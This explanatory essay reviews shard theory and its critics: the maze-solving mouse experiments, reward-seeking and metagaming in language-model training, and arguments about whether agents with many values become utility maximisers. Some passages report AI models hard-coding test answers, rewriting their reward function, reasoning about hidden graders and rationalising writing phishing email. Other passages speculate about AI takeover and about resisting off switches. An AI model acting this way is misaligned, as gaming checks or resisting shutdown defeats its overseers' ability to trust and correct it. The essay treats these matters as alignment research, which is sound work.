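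Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for agents that want something else that always accompanies the reward. If the target in every training task is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Turner makes the same point about evolution, which selected for reproduction without making it animals' main aim.

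An agent that doesn't maximise reward may still maximise something else. The cleaning robot could have a single utility function that counts the rubbish in bins, so the claim that values depend on context needs its own argument. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) treats the two claims separately. It explains why an agent might not maximise reward by distinguishing between working out the best action afresh each time and relying on stored responses that worked before, much as a program can look up its moves in a table. It then considers why the stored behaviour should split into pieces. The update rule partly explains this, because reward strengthens only the computations that were active at the time. But a network could still learn one general rule that works in every context.

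### How shards differ from heuristics and subagents

Shards are more flexible than simple habits but less independent than the members of John Wentworth's pizza committee, each with its own preferences. Suppose a child who likes juice sees a pouch on a high shelf for the first time.

| Model of the child | What guides behaviour | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility maximiser | One ranking of outcomes, used everywhere | The child fetches a chair if the juice is worth the effort, and may already have been searching for juice |
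| Bag of heuristics | Rules that link a situation to an action | No rule covers high shelves, so the child does nothing |
| Subagents | Parts that each pursue a goal | One part plans a climb, and a part that wants to avoid falling may object |
| Shards | Influences that share a planner | The sight of juice brings a plan for climbing to mind |

The distinction between context-dependent values and subagents is blurred. A writer on subagent models of the mind replied to LawrenceC that the subagents in his models could also be inactive most of the time, or act from habit. LawrenceC agreed that the two accounts had a lot in common, though he found it odd to call a habit an agent.

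A vaguer definition also makes the theory harder to test. An observer can divide almost any agent's behaviour into parts and call them shards, just as Shah could write a utility function for a twitching robot. LawrenceC knew of no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. The theory doesn't specify how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines their influences.

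### The nine theses

LawrenceC divides shard theory into nine claims:

1. Agents are best modelled as collections of shards.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and not raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards influence a planner in ways that past reward has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent ends up pursuing.
5. Shards that pursue a goal strategically in every context will gain control of the agent.
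6. The values an agent acquires depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and hardly at all on the design of its network.
7. Developers can reliably shape those values by choosing which behaviour to reward and when.
8. Researchers need not treat *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions, as a separate problem.
9. Shard theory is a good account of how humans form values.

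Someone could accept the first four and reject the rest. Turner himself has said it may have been a mistake to call the whole collection a theory.

A simple example illustrates the first half of the sixth thesis. Suppose a program initially estimates the value of each of two doors at zero and always picks the door with the higher estimate. If it tries the left door first and finds £1, it will choose that door forever, even if there is £10 behind the other. The second half is more doubtful. LawrenceC cites small networks that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face) by combining waves of different frequencies. A transformer used three to five frequencies, while a simpler network of comparable size used up to 50. The frequencies also varied with the transformers' random starting values, even though the training data were the same. This variation casts doubt on the seventh thesis,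 which requires developers to be able to predict what training will produce.

The fifth thesis describes how a collection of shards might change. A shard for staying healthy might steer a person away from the sweet shop, so that the shard for sweets gets no more reinforcement and gradually loses influence. LawrenceC expects agents to become more coherent over time, but doubts that this requires one shard to defeat the others. On the ninth thesis, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn them almost from scratch.

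The theory's reasons for optimism about safety come largely from its seventh and eighth theses. Having many context-dependent values isn't enough to make an AI safe, because developers would also have to know how to produce the right ones.

### The mouse and the cheese

LawrenceC suggested looking for shards inside a small trained agent. A team supervised by Turner did this with a network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). The network was one of fifteen that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained, and it has 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each direction the mouse can move.

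The researchers trained the mouse on 100,000 mazes, giving it a reward of 10 whenever it reached a piece of cheese. The cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. By the end of training, the mouse found it nearly every time. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere in new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top right instead, and sometimes reached neither.

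Mini and colleagues tested whether features of the maze could predict which way the mouse would go, using about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with more than a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

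One of those distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and it mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps the mouse had to walk. Suppose the cheese is twelve steps from the fork in two mazes, but in one it is close to the fork in a straight line, just on the other side of a wall. The mouse is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall. An agent that weighed only the cheese against the length of the walk would treat the two mazes alike. The mouse behaves more as if being near cheese activates a pull towards it, as shard theory would predict.

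The researchers then looked at 128 *channels* about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of these channels, the high values appeared wherever the cheese was. To check that the channels affected behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

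The researchers could also redirect the mouse without further training. When they raised one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed for the matching part of the maze. This worked better for some places than for others. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability per step that the mouse would walk straight to the target was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

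In another test, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They built a similar set of numbers for the top right corner. Adding those drew the mouse towards the corner, though subtracting them didn't keep it away. Subtracting the cheese numbers while adding the corner numbers produced both effects. The tendencies to seek the cheese and the corner therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

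### Two values or one faulty detector?

It is less clear that the researchers found values. A reader pointed out that the 11 channels might hold the network's estimate of where the cheese is, in which case changing them would redirect the mouse without changing its goal. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simpler parts that don't look like motivation by themselves. That is true, but the reader's interpretation could still be right. Subtracting the cheese numbers often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, as one would expect if they record a location.

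*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the same network and suggests that the mouse may ignore the cheese because particular channels become unreliable in unfamiliar mazes. The network may just be worse at detecting cheese in new places, in which case it need not have a rival goal that wins in some contexts. But this would not explain why the mouse is drawn to the corner. Supporters of shard theory note that "go to the top right" was never a perfect strategy in training, because the mouse could enter the block of 25 squares and still miss the cheese. Training therefore did not simply pick one of two goals that earned full reward, and it seems to have left the network with both a useful tendency to go to the corner and a tendency to approach nearby cheese.

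The experiment therefore gives good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce near-perfect results in training without producing an agent that has one consistent goal. It gives little evidence about agents that plan, because the network has no memory from one step to the next and its design makes it hard to search through possible routes. If the network has no planner, the experiment can't test the third thesis, that shards influence a planner. A system that can plan might work out that the cheese is what matters in every maze, or it might plan in service of whichever pull is active.

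### When a model knows what reward is

Turner limited his claim about reward to methods that adjust behaviour directly, as in the juice example. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program from Google DeepMind, works differently. It trains a network to estimate how good a position is, and at every move it searches ahead for positions with high estimates. Defenders of shard theory answer that AlphaZero uses the network to find strong moves and does not plan to tamper with the network's output. Even so, AlphaZero, which was also trained by reinforcement learning, comes much closer to maximising one quantity than the mouse does.

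LawrenceC has a more general objection to the fourth thesis. In a single maze task, a network can do well by pursuing something that correlates with reward, like the top right corner, but that goal no longer helps if developers also train it to write sonnets and fix code. More varied tasks share fewer features apart from the reward itself, so training will favour agents that represent the reward and aim for it directly. He thinks reward-seeking is quite likely by default, though far from inevitable. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that developers don't want this outcome and will change the training when they see signs of it. A defender of Turner's view gave a 2–5% chance that agents will decide *primarily* on the basis of something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that reward will have at least some weight of its own.

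Turner has since become less confident. In 2022 he argued that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so it has no reward-seeking thoughts for training to strengthen. He now says he overlooked that language models read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

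Turner still denies that *reward hacking*, as people usually report it, refutes his view. A coding model that hard-codes the answers to its tests has found an unintended way to pass them, but getting a high reward may not be its goal. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude through a series of steps towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude rewrote the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong tendency to tamper with the reward, but weaker evidence about whether agents choose ordinary actions because they expect reward. He grants that nobody knows how to test for that reliably.

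More recent experiments address this question more directly. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which hints about what will earn reward conflict with a direct instruction. As a model went through reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, it increasingly followed the hints. o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, followed them less often than a version from late in this training. A likely explanation is that safety training came in between and either removed the tendency or hid it.

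In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same part of o3's training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task as presented, such as what a hidden grader will check. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, saw metagaming increase in safety tests, capability tests and even games. The increase began before the model had any safety training, so safety training can't have started it. But a model may think about the grader because it values the grade, or because guessing what the grader rewards helps it work out an ambiguous task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that these two reasons may be hard to tell apart.

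Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), also from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a method for measuring reward-seeking because a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. One of their examples of this is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there.

The toy environment is a problem for the fourth thesis. Turner's robot had no reason to care about its button, but here a model gave more weight to signs of reward as its training went on. Still, thoughts about grading seem to depend heavily on context. One of the researchers on metagaming saw many of them when models had to fix bugs in a codebase, and almost none in very simple coding tasks. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes about 100 variants of one test. The model reasoned at length about grading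 in only one of them, where the task was to write a convincing phishing email. A model like this is not a general reward maximiser, but it may have a shard for reward, which the first thesis allows even though the fourth plays it down.

### Models that reason in written steps

Shard theorists worked out their ideas before developers began training language models to write out long chains of reasoning. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks how the nine theses have held up.

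A model that reasons in writing can list several plans, compare them, and keep its aim in the text while it moves between subtasks, which the mouse could not do. If training rewards the final result, it can strengthen general habits that are useful in almost any context, such as checking a plan against the goal. This makes the third thesis more plausible, since shards now have a planner to influence. It also makes stable, long-range goals more likely than in a network that only reacts to the current picture.

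One person who replied to the question accepts shard theory as a description of current language models, because these models are not maximisers and don't treat reward as their target, but calls the theory dangerously incomplete. A more intelligent model could come to understand reward accurately and pursue it, or could reflect on its values and make them more consistent. The questioner had similarly worried that one strategic shard would end up in control, then noticed that the fifth thesis predicts this. Shard theory may therefore describe only a stage that agents pass through.

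The written reasoning offers some evidence about what the planner is doing. According to the comment with the phishing example, capabilities training can leave a model inclined to do something an aligned assistant obviously shouldn't, and the model then strains to conclude that the developers wanted this all along. If that is right, the inclination comes first and the reasoning serves it, much as the juice shard uses the infant's ability to plan. But this is one reader's interpretation of a selection of transcripts, and a model's written reasoning need not match the process that produced its choice. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also caution that thoughts about oversight may stop appearing in the text as training continues.

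## Whether reflection would turn many values into one utility function

An agent that starts with many context-dependent values could end up with a single utility function that training did not produce, if it can examine and change how it makes decisions. John Wentworth, who had previously argued the opposite, makes the most precise argument for this.

### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth's committees, whose members can each veto a trade, avoid exploitation without having a utility function. Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded him that he had left out contracts between the members. Soares wrote up one of their arguments as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, sets out Wentworth's new position, which is that members who can commit in advance will give up some of their vetoes because they all expect to do better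 that way.

In the example, the two of them share a pizza. Both rank sausage first and plain cheese last, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both Wentworth and Lorell prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either. As with the egg and the album, no utility function fits these preferences.

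Suppose they are equally likely to start the evening with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, there is a 20% chance that someone offers to swap it for anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is an 80% chance that someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. No other offers come.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Wentworth expects | Lorell expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
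| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give them up | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Wentworth gives his up, and Lorell gives his up with probability ¼ | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

If both give up their vetoes outright, Lorell loses, because the swap he dislikes comes up more often than the one he likes. So they make the contract random, with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before and the only overall change is that some of the mushroom becomes pepperoni. Both then expect to gain.

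After the draw, the pair always has a utility function. If Lorell has given up his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he has kept it, anchovy and pepperoni tie for first. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works for any finite set of options, because whenever a gap in the preferences rules out a utility function, some random contract improves on it, and any gaps that remain can count as ties.

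The contract has to be binding because, three times in four, Wentworth would want to back out. In those cases, Lorell keeps his veto and Wentworth has given his up for nothing, which leaves Wentworth expecting 1.4 instead of 1.5.

On any one evening, the contract can only turn mushroom into anchovy or anchovy into pepperoni, and the pair as a committee prefers neither change. Only the overall odds improve. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that this is enough, because a rational agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of outcomes it likes more. Under the rival principle, an agent may turn down such a gamble if doing so is certain not to leave it with an outcome it likes less than the one it would have got by accepting. The two pizza eaters would sign either way, since each has his own utility function and expects to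 gain. An agent whose preference gaps don't come from members like these would sign only if Francis and Gustafsson are right.

Wentworth and Lorell list several further assumptions. Both members must have the same beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no probabilities that both would accept (though they could then bet against each other). They must also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This combination would be strange in one person, but it makes more sense if evolution, a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. Members who did look ahead when trading would value mushroom partly for what they could swap it for later, so they would have to agree on a policy that changes with time and information.

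Commenters added that some changes are irreversible, so a contract that relies on swapping back later can't always work. Drawing up contracts also takes resources, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics shows that people with private information can't always reach every deal that would benefit them. Wentworth and Lorell reply half-jokingly to economists who doubt that markets behave like a single agent. They argue that if profitable contracts were missing, these economists could have become rich by charging to arrange them, yet they aren't rich.

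### Can an agent keep its gaps?

Thornley replied that the pair lose out only because they consider one swap at a time. His *Caprice Rule* tells an agent to reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something better on at least one of its utility functions and worse on none. The agent can choose freely among the rest. If the pair have mushroom and know they can trade it for anchovy and then pepperoni, they make both swaps without any contract. They still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy when nothing else is on offer.

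An agent that can't foresee the later offer will miss out on the pepperoni, but it won't know it did, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A designer who knew about the offer might have a reason to change them. Thornley grants that training could also change them, and that this might be hard to avoid. But a designer who wants an AI that accepts being shut down may prefer to leave the gaps in its preferences.

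Filling a gap doesn't always reduce the losses, either. Suppose an agent that can't look ahead picks A over B with probability *p*. In half of cases, picking B would lead to an improved A, so picking A is a mistake. In the other half, picking A would lead to an improved B, so picking B is a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is.

Wentworth answered that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley extended his rule to cover this by treating an uncertain future offer as a lottery. A commenter objected that the agent could still choose badly. Suppose it can either keep A or take B, with a 50% chance of then swapping B for an improved A. If it takes B and swaps when possible, it ends up with either something better than A or something it can't compare with A. Neither is worse than A, so the commenter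 argued that the agent should take B.

Thornley showed that this principle leads to cycles. In one example, someone can't compare a career as an accountant with a career as a musician, even if the pay for either changes by a pound. One coin toss decides all the outcomes below.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | musician | musician |
| 2 | musician, £1 less | accountant, £1 more |
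| 3 | accountant | accountant |
| 4 | accountant, £1 less | musician, £1 more |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads and not comparable on tails, so the principle ranks option 1 above option 2. By the same reasoning, it ranks 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1. The commenter's principle would therefore replace a gap in the ranking with a cycle, which is worse.

Petersen went further in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proving that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. At each point, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and rules out any that it previously ranked below another of them. Petersen also addressed *trammelling*, his name for the process Steiner worried about, in which such an agent slowly comes to act as if it had no gaps. For foreseeable choices, he answers with the example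 of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it has not started to prefer hay.

Offers that the agent had never imagined are harder to deal with, because its past choices can then restrict its later ones. Petersen proves a limit on this restriction for an agent whose options fall into groups, where it can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many unimagined offers the agent gets, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. For example, a traveller who can't compare mountains with beaches may become more selective about which mountain and which beach, but never has to prefer one kind of holiday to the other.

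Wentworth wasn't satisfied, because the safety of an off switch depends on what the agent does after choosing a plan. An agent with no preference between a plan in which someone presses the switch and one in which nobody does might pick one at random, then carry it out by pressing the switch itself or by keeping others from pressing it. Petersen answered that Thornley's full proposal has extra requirements to prevent this, and that the gaps in the agent's preferences help by giving it nothing to gain from making a press more or less likely. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all the requirements together would behave.

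Thornley points out a more basic weakness. Agents usually resist losing a preference, because their later choices would go against what they want now. But if a gap between two options turns into a preference for one, the agent loses nothing by its present standards, since it found both acceptable. So although an agent can avoid losses without filling its gaps, it has no obvious reason to protect them. If training or self-modification favours complete preferences even slightly, the agent may not resist.

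### Narrow values becoming broad ones

A contract leaves each part's values unchanged and sets out how to trade them off. In *Value systematization*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes a deeper change, where an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who cares about a sister, a neighbour and a stray cat might come to see these as cases of caring about suffering wherever it occurs. Ngo suspects this is the most plausible way for AI systems to acquire misaligned goals broad enough to motivate a takeover. A coding AI that values passing tests, closing tickets and finishing jobs quickly might come to value completing tasks in general, which would give it a reason to want more computers and fewer interruptions.

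Ngo is frustrated with shard theory because he thinks it neglects the question of how shards might develop into a rational maximiser. He doesn't consider it a theory or even a hypothesis, since machine-learning researchers already tend to assume that neural networks are collections of heuristics. He thinks a useful version would explain how simple heuristics combine into larger parts that pursue goals more and more consistently, an idea he traces to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Shard theorists have instead stressed that most shards optimise only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo thinks they neglected the question because they were so keen to refute the picture of a rational maximiser.

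Another critic was kinder but pointed out the same gap. Shard theory starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, but doesn't explain how one becomes the other. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He said he had once written about the question in some detail, but had burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had also wanted to find out first whether real networks develop several situational values at all, which led to the experiments on the maze-solving mouse.

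It isn't obvious why an agent would systematise its values. Ngo's reason is that an agent with two conflicting rules has no procedure for deciding between them. One commenter asked why it couldn't just follow whichever rule feels stronger at the time, as people do every day. Another suggested that people simplify their values because explicit reasoning can't handle anything complicated, or because moral philosophers gain status from neat theories. The limits of explicit reasoning might also affect an AI that reasons in words, though the status motive probably wouldn't.

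An agent could also broaden its plans without broadening its values. An AI that cares only about Alice and Bob might start planning on the scale of whole countries and find that it can help them most by improving the economy. That would help millions of other people, but the AI would stop helping them once doing so no longer benefited Alice and Bob. Human experience doesn't settle whether this is more common than a broadening of values. Ngo's example of systematisation is the utilitarian, whose ordinary concern for others has grown into a commitment to maximise welfare everywhere. A sceptic replied that many self-described hardcore utilitarians look more like people whose verbal reasoning conflicts with the rest of their mind.

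### How shards might settle their disputes

Wei Dai asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximiser anyway. The shards might agree on a compromise utility function, or a coalition of them might overpower the rest.

Turner expects many such agents to become maximisers, but he considers this a fairly mild claim. His example is an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its concern for dogs makes it daydream at work, so it gets less done and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. A way of deciding that avoided this waste would serve both concerns better. But Turner thinks the agent would choose a utility function as a tool for serving the values it already has. It would reject any function it could foresee leading to a universe full of tiny objects that only technically count as dogs and diamonds. It also wouldn't spend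 much effort on being consistent in situations it never expects to meet.

The agent may have many ways to remove the waste. Suppose it has ten working hours, and now spends five usefully on diamonds, three usefully on dogs and two daydreaming. It could spend six hours on diamonds and four on dogs, seven and three, or five and five, without giving either less time than before. The choice between these splits, and so the final utility function, would depend partly on the shards' relative power. If the diamond shard dominates the agent's planning, it might get seven hours, or it might leave no time for dogs. That second outcome would be a takeover, which LawrenceC's fifth thesis predicts for shards that plan strategically in every context.

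Wei Dai wondered why the agent wouldn't simply write down an explicit utility function covering both values. That would guarantee that they never got in each other's way again, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier to merge with similar agents. He also listed ways in which this could go wrong:

- The shards might choose a bad utility function, because individual shards need not be very intelligent or rational.
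- They might choose one that suits the AI but not us, since its shards and their relative strengths needn't match ours.
- Competition might force the AI to become a maximiser before it was ready, just as people find it hard to stop their own AI arms race.

Turner's answer works best against the danger that the agent will make a bad choice, provided it can foresee the results. It offers less protection against an outcome that the AI's shards would favour and people would hate. In the same exchange, Turner said that AI systems could certainly become autonomous planners over long periods, especially if people train them to. He doubted that they would have the internal structure that older theories of AI risk assume. But if he is right that many shard-based agents end up as maximisers, his disagreement with those theories is largely about which utility function the agents end up with.

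### Would an AI trained on diamonds still want diamonds?

Turner and Soares have argued about this using the problem of designing an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. Researchers at MIRI had posed the problem to learn how to make an AI pursue any specified goal at all. They chose diamond because it is easy to define, and they let designers assume unlimited computing power.

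Turner proposed a training story with a more modest target, an agent that values diamonds among other things. A developer shapes a network's rewards so that it learns to seek out diamonds, trying to give it a diamond shard while it is still fairly simple. By the time the network is capable enough to detect its own shards, the diamond shard should be strong enough to influence how the network changes itself. The later agent would then still produce a great deal of diamond, even if its final values are a compromise between that shard and others.

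Soares objects that an AI trained only on diamonds never learns to think, so developers must add tasks that require thinking. Rewards for those tasks will strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He adds that the AI's concern for diamonds may be slightly wrong, since it could learn to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds, all of which went together with diamonds in training.

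Soares worries mainly about reflection. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but people have dropped nuclear bombs. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as nearby ones, or might dismiss the reluctance to kill at close range as squeamishness. The stronger feeling may not win, since someone who loves mocking their opponents may also feel faintly uneasy about it and, on reflection, side with the unease. Soares sees nothing in Turner's proposal that would make the AI settle on diamonds, and he expects it to fill the universe with something else.

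How much diamond survives depends on how the final utility function combines the AI's values. Suppose the AI gives diamond a weight of 0.6 and glitter 0.4, and a tonne of diamond scores 1 on each value. The AI then invents spangle, which contains no diamond but glitters five times as much as diamond does.

| Material | Diamond score | Glitter score | Weighted sum per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
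| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| Spangle | 0 | 5 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

An AI that adds up these scores makes only spangle, even though it gives diamond the greater weight. If it instead takes the square root of each total before applying the weights, its best mix is 45% diamond and 55% spangle.

The second AI would satisfy Turner but not Soares, who says that making a decent amount of diamond alongside lots of other things was not the problem MIRI set, although he counts it as more progress than making a little. Soares has the stronger argument on the original problem. On Turner's modest version, he shows that nobody can yet predict what reflection will do. That gives little reason to be confident that the diamond shard will survive, but it does not show that it won't.

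### Is a utility maximiser really the end of the road?

People expect all these routes to lead towards expected-utility maximisation because they think a maximiser would have no reason to change further. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked on decision theory at MIRI, disagrees. He argues that reflectively stable agents are *updateless*, meaning that when they observe something, they still care about the possible worlds in which they would have observed something else.

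The standard illustration is *counterfactual mugging*. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $1 million only if it predicts you would have paid on tails.

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected value before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | −$50 | +$1,000,000 | $499,975 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

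Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $50. An agent that stops considering the heads outcome at this point will refuse. But before the toss, the same agent would want to become one that pays, so it isn't reflectively stable. An updateless agent pays without having to modify itself.

This seems to clash with independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which of them you prefer. Let N be keeping the $50, P be paying it, and M be whatever happens on heads. N is better than P on its own, but a 50% chance of P with M otherwise is better than a 50% chance of N with M otherwise. The commenter who worked this out also pointed out that M is worth $1 million if you would pay and nothing if you wouldn't, so the third option isn't the same in both mixtures. An agent that applies expected utility to whole policies will pay without breaking any axiom.

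The argument for independence imagines an agent that prefers X to Y, but prefers a 50% chance of Y to a 50% chance of X when the other outcome is Z in both cases. The agent starts with the lottery between X and Z and pays a penny to switch to the one between Y and Z. If it then gets Y, it pays another penny to exchange Y for X. Whether it ends up with X or Z, it could have had the same outcome for free by keeping the first lottery. Garrabrant objects that this argument works only if the agent, after the toss, stops caring about the branch in which it would have got Z. An updateless agent remembers why it chose Y as part of the whole lottery, so it declines the second trade and loses nothing needlessly.

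Garrabrant thinks that anyone convinced by this money pump should be suspicious of updatelessness, and that anyone who accepts updatelessness loses a main reason to believe in utility functions. He claims only that rational agents don't need utility functions, not that they can't have them. The best-known updateless decision theories use expected utility, but he says they could instead start from any complete ranking of lotteries, even one that violates independence. He also says that nobody really understands decision theory yet.

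Some people found the premise hard to accept, and to one of them it seemed crazy to base a choice on possibilities that the choice can't affect. Garrabrant pointed to counterfactual mugging as a case where your disposition to pay on tails does affect what you get on heads. Vladimir Nesov raised the subtler problem that an agent that picks one policy for its whole existence makes only one decision, so that decision has no others to be consistent with. Coherence between decisions presumably matters somehow, and pure updatelessness doesn't explain how.

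Updatelessness may also explain why Thornley's agents can keep their preferential gaps. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* was about 80% confident that the Caprice Rule amounts to choosing an acceptable policy at the start and sticking to it. Such an agent has no reason to modify itself. The commenter added that any single run of its behaviour could have come from a utility maximiser. Thornley disagreed that this makes the agent indistinguishable from a maximiser, because it can choose differently when it faces the same options again, or refuse to give anything up to make one of two outcomes more likely, even after one of them is slightly improved. This difference matters a great deal to anyone relying on the gap to keep an off switch usable, though an observer who saw only one run might never notice it.

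Defenders of the maximiser can accept much of this. One said he wasn't claiming that it was reflectively stable, only that it was the "least obviously reflectively unstable thing" he knew of. Wei Dai likewise considers a goal-directed optimiser the only known structure that is anywhere near stable, though he doesn't want to overstate how near or rule out finding another. Someone who favours modelling agents as predictors argued instead that an agent improves until it predicts its environment perfectly, at which point an outside observer can't tell the agent from its environment. His opponent asked whether this meant that every agent ends up as a rock.

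The lack of a better candidate is a good reason to study maximisers, but it is weaker evidence that AI systems will become maximisers. Garrabrant doesn't expect trained systems to be updateless either, at least when humans might lose control of them. He thinks systems that can easily inspect and rewrite themselves could become reflectively stable quite quickly after that. He also thinks the usual reasons for expecting them to develop a utility function are equally reasons to expect them to become updateless.

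## What experiments on language models show about coherence

Researchers can test whether today's language models choose as if they had a single utility function, although nobody can yet watch an AI rebuild its own values on reflection. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of these choices, on 23 chat models of very different sizes. They concluded that as models get larger, their preferences become more coherent and they look more like expected-utility maximisers.

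### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. Each question offered a model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders because models often favour one letter. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program picked the pairs most likely to be informative.

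A model doesn't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a *Thurstonian* model, a statistical model that allows for noise. It treats the utility of each outcome x as varying from one question to the next, in a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time. If the difference in means is 2, it picks x about 98% of the time. The researchers then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted answers they had not used in the fitting.

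They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Property | Measure | Change as capability rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | How decisively the model picks one outcome, whatever the order | Rises |
| Transitivity | Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | Falls below 1% in the largest models |
| Fit to one scale | Accuracy of the utilities on new pairs | Rises |
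| Expected utility | Difference between a lottery's utility and the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities | Shrinks |
| Use of the utilities | Share of free-text answers that name the outcome with the highest utility | Rises to over 60% |

A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic, so a rate below 1% is a real regularity. The lottery test is also informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that a lottery's utility will match the expected utility of its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between gambles, but here the spacing between utilities comes from how consistently a model answers. The match was closer in more capable models, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". For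 these lotteries, the correlation between MMLU score and the size of the discrepancy was −0.68.

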